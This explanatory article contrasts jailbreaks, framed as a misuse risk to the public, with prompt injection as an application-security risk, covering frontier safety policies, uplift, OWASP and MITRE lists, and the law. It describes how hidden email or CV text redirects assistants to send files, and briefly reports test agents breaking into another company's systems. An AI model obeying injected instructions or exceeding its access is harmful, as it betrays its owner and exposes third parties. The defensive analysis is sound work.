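# Jailbreaks as a Misuse Risk to the Public and as a Vulnerability in Applications

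## What are jailbreaks and prompt injections, and whom do they harm?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon. A prompt injection is an input, such as a line in an email, that makes a model depart from what an application's builders intended, for example by forwarding private files. Both attacks usually consist of ordinary language, and both work against the large language models behind chatbots, coding tools and office assistants. AI companies' safety policies treat jailbreaks as a danger to the public, because a jailbroken model might help someone commit a serious crime. Software security specialists mostly list jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection that threatens the organization running the software and its users.

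The word "jailbreak" first described people breaking their smartphones out of the manufacturer's "jail" of restrictions, according to Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* (Ho, 2024). The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

### The parts of a language model application

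A large language model is a program that continues text. It predicts the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, adds it, and repeats. The company that trains the model is the developer, and an organization that builds or runs a product on the model is a deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a financial assistant as an example of how the parts fit together. The deployer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software usually places ahead of all other text. In this example, the instructions are to be a helpful financial assistant and to be concise. A customer then types a user message asking for a company's cash flow. The software searches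 a store of documents and copies the relevant passages, perhaps a quarterly earnings announcement, into the same text. Many applications also have tools, which are functions for jobs such as searching a mailbox, sending a message or running code. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next round. An application that loops in this way is an agent.

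By the time the model answers, the deployer's instructions, the customer's question, the documents and the tool results form one continuous text. In the August 2025 talk *The Lethal Trifecta*, Willison calls this joining of trusted instructions and untrusted input "the original sin of AI engineering".

Databases had a similar flaw. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database so that it cannot be interpreted as a command. Language models have no equivalent. David C (2025) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model only predicts the next token and has no internal separation between data and instructions. Deployers can mark some passages as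 data, and developers can train models to give genuine instructions priority. These measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. A year earlier, Ho had reported an expectation at Microsoft that newer model architectures would do better. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection an unsolved security problem.

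The mix-up can happen without an attacker. In *Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts, Willison (2025) describes a system that answered questions from some software's documentation. Someone asked it for the meaning of life. The documentation didn't cover that, but this kind of search always returns its closest match, which was a usage example where a person had told a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. That instruction went into the prompt with the question, and Willison counts the result as an accidental prompt injection.

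### Safeguards, jailbreaks and injections

A safeguard is any measure against harmful use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts for abuse, and limit who can use a model or how much they can use it. Deployers can add rules in the system prompt. Either can also run a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Classifiers add a second layer of protection, but attackers can target them too, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that they may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

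A jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards, and the output it unlocks can be mild or serious. Microsoft (2024), in *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*, gives a chatbot that talks like a pirate as a mild example and detailed instructions for illegal activities as a serious one. Jailbreaks also differ in how many harmful requests they unblock. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for a wide range, so its user doesn't need a new one for each question. Universality is separate from transferability, which means that a technique also works on models other than the one it was found on.

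In a direct prompt injection, the user types the text that overrides the deployer's instructions. Willison gives the example of a translation service whose user asks for a pirate poem in Spanish and gets one. The request bypasses no safeguard against harm, so this is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak. In an indirect prompt injection, the text is in something the model reads, such as a web page, a document or an email. The attacker needs no account or contact with the service, only control over one item that the model will later read.

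A jailbreak can also happen without any application around the model. Some refusals come from training alone. Willison points out that Meta's Llama 2 resisted many harmful requests even without a system prompt. A user who gets such a model to comply has not overridden a deployer's instructions, because there were none.

### Two attacks compared

Suppose a user asks a public chatbot how to make a toxic gas, and the model refuses. The user keeps changing the wording and context until the model gives instructions that work.

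The attacker here is the user, who got what they asked for. The deployer has lost no data, and other customers' conversations are still private. Microsoft similarly said that a jailbreak its researchers discovered defeated content filtering but did not directly threaten other users' privacy or the AI system's security. The people in danger are those the gas might reach, who may never have used the chatbot. How much the conversation added to their danger depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what the user could already do with other available tools.

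Jailbreaks mainly get around rules set by the model's developer, who also has to do most of the repair. A deployer can put a filter in front of the model but usually has little power over how the developer trains it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, makes a similar distinction in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. It says that deployers can build protections against prompt injection into system prompts and input handling, but that preventing jailbreaks effectively requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

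Suppose a woman has an AI assistant that can read her email, open her files and send messages. A stranger sends her an email and hides a line in it, perhaps in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to find certain files and send them to an outside address. When she asks for a summary of her new mail, the assistant reads the hidden line along with everything else, treats it as an instruction and uses her access rights to send the files.

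She is both the user and the victim, which Vassilev and colleagues observe is true in many indirect injections. If the files belong to her employer, the employer is a victim too. The stranger's line need not trigger a safeguard against dangerous content, since forwarding a file is a normal thing for an email assistant to do. The assistant instead broke a rule about whose instructions it should follow.

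A developer can train the model to follow injected instructions less often, but the dependable fix is in the application's design, which is the deployer's responsibility. David C recommends lowering a model's privileges to the level of whichever party's text it is processing, a principle that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to send files, whatever the email contained.

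| | A chatbot gives dangerous instructions | An email assistant sends files to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The user | An outsider who never touches the assistant |
| Whose rules does the attack break? | Mainly the developer's limits on harmful content | The owner's and the deployer's rules on whose instructions count |
| Who is harmed? | Members of the public | The assistant's owner, and her employer if the files are its property |
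| Who can fix it? | Mainly the developer, through training and classifiers | Mainly the deployer, by limiting what the assistant can do; the developer can lower the odds |

The table's entries would differ in other cases. Several writers use the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV to make an employer's screening software approve it. The employer is then the deployer, the user and a victim, and the other applicants lose out too. The term "indirect" describes only how the text reached the model, so it doesn't identify who is harmed.

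### The dispute over terms

People who work on these attacks disagree on whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection, in large part because some define injection more broadly than others.

OWASP's 2025 entry has the widest definition, under which a prompt injection occurs whenever a prompt changes the model's behaviour or output in ways nobody intended. Jailbreaking is one form of it, in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. This definition suits a company that is about to release an application, because the team can check for every sort of hostile input together. OWASP's list is influential, and SC Media reports that prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition. According to the internet company Akamai, the new edition also has a wider definition of the attack surface. But under a single heading, the toxic gas and the stolen files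 become two instances of one problem. A deployer who works through the list asks what an attack could do to the application, and can easily miss the bystander in the gas example.

In the March 2024 post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", Willison objects to merging the two terms and separates them by what the attacker targets. Jailbreaks target the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injections target applications that join untrusted text to a trusted prompt, and an attack that doesn't involve this joining is not a prompt injection. By this test, a jailbreak of a bare model cannot be a prompt injection, although OWASP's definition always counts it as one.

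The distinction matters to buyers of security products because a detector trained on known jailbreaks may well block a request for a napalm recipe but let through a request to forward the latest sales figures, which contains nothing that looks forbidden. Willison also wants to keep prompt injection out of arguments about censorship. People who dislike safety filters sometimes dismiss it as part of the same issue, although they too would want an assistant that does not send their password-reset emails to an attacker.

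Willison's treatment of jailbreaks is less convincing. He says their most common result is embarrassment, when someone gets a model to produce something offensive and publishes a screenshot. He treats help with a real crime as a theoretical worst case, because motivated criminals have plenty of other sources. This is a claim about how much uplift the models of early 2024 gave criminals, and it gets weaker as models come to offer more than those other sources do. Readers who adopt Willison's distinction may also adopt this ranking of the risks, although the distinction does not depend on it.

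The same post concedes that the distinction does not always hold in practice. Some chat products keep part of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection can produce a jailbreak. Jailbreaking techniques can also break defences against injection. Willison doubted that the separate meanings would survive common usage, but some people have since adopted them. Sander Schulhoff, who used to regard jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, explains in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) how an online conversation prompted a change of mind.

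Van hamme, in *Unmasking Prompt Injection Attacks*, distinguishes the two differently, calling jailbreaking a goal and prompt injection a method. This explains why they overlap. An attacker can use injection for jailbreaking, but also for phishing or theft, and can prepare a jailbreak by other means, such as tampering with the data a model learns from.

The NIST taxonomy is also organized around goals. Security specialists have long sorted attacks by whether they disrupt a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, "misuse enablement", in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, including those that protect other people. They define a jailbreak as an attack by the primary user to get around limits on a model's output. For indirect injection, they list the three older goals. The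 added category lets the taxonomy treat the chatbot example as a problem in its own right, since a system can stay available, do its other work correctly and leak nothing, yet still help someone hurt a third party. But they deliberately leave open which misuse the owner wants to prevent, so the category includes both a forbidden joke and a recipe for poison gas and doesn't help distinguish a trivial jailbreak from a catastrophic one.

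Microsoft sorts attacks by where the text comes from. Ho distinguishes direct prompt attacks, also known as jailbreaks, from indirect ones, and considers the indirect ones riskier because they can give outsiders access to privileged information. This scheme makes it easy to tell whether an outsider could carry out an attack. It is less good at separating a user who wants dangerous instructions from one who wants the deployer's confidential system prompt, since both type their attacks directly. The risk ranking makes sense for an organization with data to lose. Ho's example of a jailbreak is a customer service tool that produces offensive content, which mostly embarrasses the deployer. Someone worried about poison gas could well consider direct attacks the greater risk.

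These word choices reflect two views of why the attacks matter. In the misuse framing, a jailbreak matters because its user can then harm the public, while in the application-security framing, a jailbreak or a prompt injection matters because it harms the deployer or the deployer's data or users.

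## Why do frontier safety policies treat jailbreaks as a danger to the public?

A frontier safety policy describes the catastrophes that a developer's highly capable AI models could contribute to and the precautions the developer will take. Twelve developers have published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The policies include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026).

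These three companies all worry about jailbreaks because, once a model could help someone kill large numbers of people, a jailbreak would bypass the safeguards that stop anyone with an account from getting that help.

### From a threat model to a release

Each policy is based on threat models, which describe who might cause a catastrophe, how they would do it, and how an AI model would help. A common one involves a novice with some scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon but doesn't know how. OpenAI limits its framework to "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework also requires the threat to be new, meaning that the same attacker could not do as much with older tools, and the harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

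The company then defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could make the threat real. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon and use it. OpenAI's "High" threshold also concerns novices, and Google DeepMind refers to attackers with low to medium resources.

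Next, testers estimate whether a model has reached the threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software available. This in effect measures what the model could do once a jailbreak has succeeded. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. The company treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after it is released. Google DeepMind allows for this with alert thresholds, which should give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

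How much a jailbreak matters depends on whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model that is below every threshold, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to a catastrophe. In April 2025, OpenAI still believed that its most advanced models lacked those abilities, even with no safeguards in place. Someone who jailbreaks a model like that may get offensive or illegal material, but not the help that these policies are meant to prevent. A model above a threshold can give that help if its safeguards fail, so the company has to show that attackers can't easily get around them.

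OpenAI lists three arguments that could show this. The first is that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try jailbreaks. The second is that monitoring will stop malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, even if some jailbreaks work. The third is that the company limits access to people it trusts. Developers can combine these approaches. Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still describes the safeguards it planned in October 2024, which had four layers: access controls, classifiers that filter in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for detecting and patching new jailbreaks.

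Companies use several layers of defense because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and relies on monitoring to catch the ones that succeed. Google DeepMind assesses whether attackers are likely to get through by looking at how often a model refuses and how well it resists jailbreaks. For a model at a critical level, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

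An attacker could also avoid the safeguards by stealing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. The policies therefore require protection against theft.

Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. Outside experts may advise or review, but none of the three policies gives them a veto. Each company therefore judges whether its own jailbreak defences are good enough, even though it has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

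### Uplift, and the jailbreaks that these policies ignore

Uplift, the help a model adds beyond other available tools, can be small for each attacker and still matter to the public. Suppose a thousand people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of success. On average, one will succeed every hundred years. If a model raises each person's chance to one in 10,000, one will succeed every ten years. The risk to the public is then ten times higher, even though almost everyone who tries still fails.

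The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these measure the total uplift, which could otherwise grow unnoticed if each model added only a little to the one before it.

A single jailbreak is more usefully compared with the tools attackers already have. In a 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak with the same result would add nothing today.

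Most jailbreaks fall outside these policies because they don't help anyone cause a catastrophe. A chatbot that someone has tricked into swearing or telling a racist joke may upset people and embarrass the company, but it doesn't make anyone better at building weapons. Anthropic does not try to prevent techniques that reveal its models' system prompts, and publishes those prompts itself. A dangerous-sounding fact is also of little help to an attacker if it is in any chemistry textbook. Companies have other rules for many lesser harms. OpenAI, for example, moved political persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and deals with it through usage rules and investigations.

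Narrow jailbreaks matter less than universal ones because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need correct help with most of them. A universal jailbreak could supply that help throughout, while a technique that unblocks one answer leaves the novice without help on the rest. Governments may take narrow jailbreaks more seriously. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic suspend its Claude Fable 5 model over what the company considered a narrow jailbreak.

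These priorities affect where companies spend their effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that the institute's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment. A screenshot of a chatbot being abusive is therefore poor evidence of how hard it is to get weapons information from the same chatbot.

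### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic first applied this reasoning on a large scale on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but it chose to act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

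Anthropic's main new safeguard against misuse was Constitutional Classifiers, a set of classifiers that block help with such weapons. The company also added monitoring, a bounty programme for people who find jailbreaks, and stronger protection for the model's weights.

Anthropic also said in its announcement that the new safeguards against misuse covered only these weapons and were aimed at universal jailbreaks, which would let someone extract a long series of answers and follow them as a workflow. The safeguards were not meant to stop narrow jailbreaks or to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent. By Anthropic's standard, a person could get Claude Opus 4 to write something hateful, or to answer one isolated chemistry question, without showing that the ASL-3 protections had failed.

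Eight days before the release, Anthropic revised its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. An earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. The company explained that it was mainly concerned about many users gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. The few employees who could steal the model would not change the risk much.

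A jailbreak can matter more than the theft of a model's weights, because a universal jailbreak is a piece of text or a method that one person can find and thousands can copy. This argument is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because a single theft would then give everyone a model without safeguards.

### What the three companies require

The companies now word their requirements differently, and they also differ on what to do when a competitor's safeguards are weaker.

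| Company | What it requires of safeguards against misuse | How competitors' models can affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, with the aim of showing that they are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking" | The company can argue that its model adds little to the existing risk, but its board and an independent trust must approve if this argument plays a major role |
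| OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | The company can adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but must say so publicly and remain more protective than that developer |
| Google DeepMind | Mitigations that bring "the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level" | The abilities and safeguards of other public models are one of the ordinary factors in judging the risk |

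Anthropic's policy addresses jailbreaks most directly, but the company does not unconditionally promise to meet the standard it describes. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the test of resistance to jailbreaking is among the recommendations. The company expects to keep meeting that test for known types of weapon, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. The industry standard is higher for models that could help a well-funded team develop a new kind of weapon. Even attackers with money and expert staff should be unlikely to jailbreak these models reliably.

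In earlier, stricter versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing a collective action problem: if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the public might end up less safe. Anthropic still commits to delay in some situations, for instance if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

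OpenAI's requirement looks firmer, since a model that reaches the High threshold must have sufficient safeguards before release. But OpenAI doesn't specify how many successful jailbreaks, or how few hours of attacker effort, would show that safeguards are insufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the safeguard sections on this point, arguing that they aren't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. The same objection applies to Google DeepMind's "acceptable level". Google DeepMind describes its assessments as partly subjective and wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, to balance safety with innovation.

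Without a numerical limit on attack success rates, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has met its own requirement. A limit would have drawbacks too, because the measured rate depends on the attacks that testers try, and a low rate is weak evidence that a model would resist a technique nobody has found yet.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, the level above High. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Further tests convinced OpenAI that Astra had reached it. In one, experts watched the model find flaws in a hardened web browser and combine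 them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser.

OpenAI's case for releasing the model used all three arguments in the framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Because it still did not refuse roughly one request in twelve, the company also relied on classifiers, monitoring and enforcement against abusive accounts. It initially restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the model's greater resistance to jailbreaks among its main safety points.

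The case shows that the framework can delay a product, since OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also shows how much discretion the company has in applying the framework. The 2025 version calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work on 18 August. By then, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its test agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, but smaller runs continued. It is debatable whether this was the halt that the framework calls for.

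### How the law took up this view

GovAI observes that companies' frontier safety policies became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers kept the policies' focus on harm to the public.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a term the Act links to a model's reach and to serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as a hostile user might. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

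The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, unlike the article, mentions jailbreaks by name. Developers sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable and adopt safeguards robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaking.

The chapter singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for each. OpenAI (2026) published the document in May to explain how its practices match the new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. The new document covers manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Legal rules can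 thus make a company assess a danger that its own policy leaves out.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities and reduce catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of casualties. The law also applies a version of the uplift test by excluding risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

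NIST takes a similar approach in AI 800-1, its voluntary draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The second draft, from January 2025, recommends that developers anticipate how people could misuse a model, protect it from theft, measure the risk and deploy the model only once they have managed that risk. It also recommends that they consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools. AI 800-1 focuses on public safety, while NIST's catalogue of attacks also covers harm to AI systems and their users.

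None of these texts specifies how hard a model must be to jailbreak. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a framework mainly has to follow it. The law makes it riskier to break a promise about safeguards, but the developer still largely decides how demanding that promise is.

### Does jailbreak resistance only buy time?

The main objection to this concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. A person who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without classifiers or monitoring. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing the weights may allow people to remove any safeguard, and Davies reports much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can change directly.

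If open-weight models keep improving at this pace, they will reach a given capability threshold some months after closed models do. A patient attacker could then use an open model instead of jailbreaking a closed one, so even a perfect defence for Claude or ChatGPT would only postpone the danger. Jailbreaking a closed model would also add little uplift once an equally capable open model without safeguards was available.

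The companies accept part of this argument. Google DeepMind states that some of its protections will do society much less good unless other developers of similar models adopt them, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its unilateral commitments. All three policies also include provisions on competitors that leave room for a company to relax its safeguards, or accept more risk, once a comparable model is available without those safeguards. As a result, the policies could require less resistance to jailbreaks just as dangerous abilities become easier to obtain.

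The reply is that defenders can use the extra time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which people who protect computer systems may have an advantage because they get the strongest tools first. They can use those tools to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything equivalent. Early access would achieve little, however, if attackers could easily jailbreak the public version of the model to unlock the same functions. OpenAI sells these tools, so it benefits commercially from this argument, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

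The value of a delay depends on the threat. Attackers can no longer use a software flaw once it has been fixed and users have installed the update, so a few months of intensive repair can do lasting good. Google DeepMind cites automated defence as one reason models with dangerous cyber abilities may not need the highest levels of security against theft. It is less optimistic about some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because defences against them are difficult to build. New vaccines, protective equipment and controls on laboratory supplies can take years, so a delay of a few months helps only if governments and companies use it to make progress on them.

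The objection also assumes that someone will release the weights of every dangerous model. Developers of open-weight models could hold back those that cross a threshold, or remove hazardous material from the training data to leave less for an attacker to unlock. If they do neither, the safeguards on closed models protect the public only from abilities that open models don't yet have.

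## Why do application-security lists treat jailbreaks as a threat to the deployer?

Application-security lists are for any organization that builds or runs software on a model, such as a shop with a chatbot on its website, whereas frontier safety policies cover a small number of very capable models. These organizations want to know what could go wrong with their own products, so the specialists who write the lists concentrate on harm to the product's owner, data and users. They include jailbreaks as one way to make an application misbehave, and write much less about how a user might harm a third party with the model's answer.

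### Who writes the lists, and for whom

The best-known list is OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications. Steve Wilson, now an executive at the security company Exabeam, founded the project, which published its first list in 2023, a 2025 edition in November 2024 and a 2026 edition in August 2026. OWASP (2026) describes the new edition as a guide for developers, software architects, security teams and chief information security officers.

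The list has no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI applications, points out that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline and that it appears in purchasing questionnaires. A company selling an AI product may therefore have to explain how it handles each of the ten risks.

Hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the 2026 edition, according to the press release announcing it (OWASP, 2026). OWASP also names several security companies as sponsors or contributors, and some of them sell protection against the risks on the list. Those vendors see many real attacks, but they also gain when customers worry about such attacks.

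In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It covers models that act, using tools and keeping memories between sessions, while the older list covers models that work as one component of an application. The first agentic entry, "agent goal hijack", covers attacks that redirect an agent to the attacker's purpose. Many applications fall under both lists, and OWASP advises their builders to read both.

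MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains two further references. One of them, ATLAS, is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, arranged by what each technique helps attackers achieve. Unlike OWASP, MITRE gives prompt injection and jailbreaking separate entries. It describes a jailbreak as a way to make a model answer freely despite its restrictions, and links the technique to gaining privileges and evading defences. A jailbreak in ATLAS is therefore often one step in a longer attack on a system. ATLAS also covers harm to bystanders, since one possible final result of an attack is "external harms", which include harm to society as well as financial and reputational damage.

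The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is MITRE's catalogue of software design and coding mistakes. Its entry on LLM prompts, CWE-1427, describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the data from the builder's instructions. MITRE explains that the consequences depend entirely on what the model is connected to. The same mistake might produce a racial slur in one product and let an attacker run code in another. The entry covers how a product is built around a model, so it is a poor fit for a jailbreak of a model on its own.

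### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

All these references are based on an older idea of security. US federal law defines information security as protecting information and information systems from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. In a hospital, confidentiality means only the right staff can read a patient's record, integrity means nobody can change a dose without permission, and availability means the record opens when a doctor needs it.

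The key word in the definition is "unauthorized", which implies that someone has the authority to decide who may do what. That is normally the system's owner, so security consists of enforcing the owner's decisions.

Most attacks on AI applications fit this model well. An email assistant that forwards private files to a stranger breaches confidentiality. If an injected instruction makes an accounting agent change a supplier's bank details, the company's records lose their integrity. An attacker who floods a chatbot with requests that need a lot of computing power can make it unavailable to everyone else.

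NIST's fourth goal, misuse enablement, is useful because the toxic gas example fits the other three badly. Giving out the recipe could be classed as a loss of integrity, since the chatbot did something its owner had forbidden, but that would put it in the same category as writing a rude poem.

It still makes sense to organize security around an application's owner, who can switch it off, reduce its permissions and pay for repairs. The owner also has a motive to act on risks to itself, but that motive is weaker when the victim is a stranger. A company may have to pay for an investigation, lawyers and compensation if it leaks its customers' data, but it might never find out that its chatbot helped a poisoner. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality.

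### The ten risks in the 2026 edition

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input makes the model depart from what the application's builders intended |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data gets out through an answer, a log or another channel |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The application has more power than its job requires, so a bad output causes real damage |
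| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset or add-on from another supplier is unsafe |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | An attacker corrupts the data or the model itself |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Someone runs up computing costs, disrupts the service or copies the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | People or software act on a wrong answer that looks credible |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Outsiders learn the instructions and other text meant only for the model |
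| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The similarity search that picks documents for the model returns or reveals the wrong ones |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places, but excessive agency drew more comment. In ReversingLabs' article on the new edition, Jeremy London of Keeper Security says that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces when the project began, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and access to files had become normal. An agent with access to a company's files can do far more damage than a chatbot that only produces text.

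Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high ranking. He argues that an AI system needs freedom to act to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could make an organization less secure. His objection is mainly to the remedy. Even if more capable agents eventually repair themselves, agents with too much power could be causing a great deal of damage today.

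A fall in rank does not necessarily mean a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling dropped five places even though OWASP widened the entry to include insecure code written by AI assistants.

OWASP's list has no separate entry for jailbreaks and still treats them as a subset of direct prompt injection, as it did in 2025. Respan reports that a separate entry, data and model poisoning, now includes attacks that remove a model's safety behaviour through fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task.

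None of the ten entries is specifically about a user who gets dangerous help from an application and uses it against someone else, but some of the risks they cover could affect people outside the application. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists biased or otherwise harmful content among the possible results of prompt injection, along with the disclosure of sensitive information. An agent with excessive powers could also send a damaging message to a stranger, and a wrong answer could hurt whoever relies on it.

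### Why prompt injection ranks first with so few incidents

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by practitioners' votes alone. According to Wilson, the risks were purely theoretical when the project began. For the 2026 edition, the project's leaders collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built software to sort the incidents by type, and 6,639 of them, about 86%, had enough detail to sort.

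The vote counted for about 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for about 25%. The project's leaders did not want one unusual year of data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners, but they considered a quarter enough to change a risk's rank when the two sources disagreed widely. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident data, and it rose from ninth place to seventh.

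Prompt injection had the opposite pattern. Practitioners voted it first, but it would have missed the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

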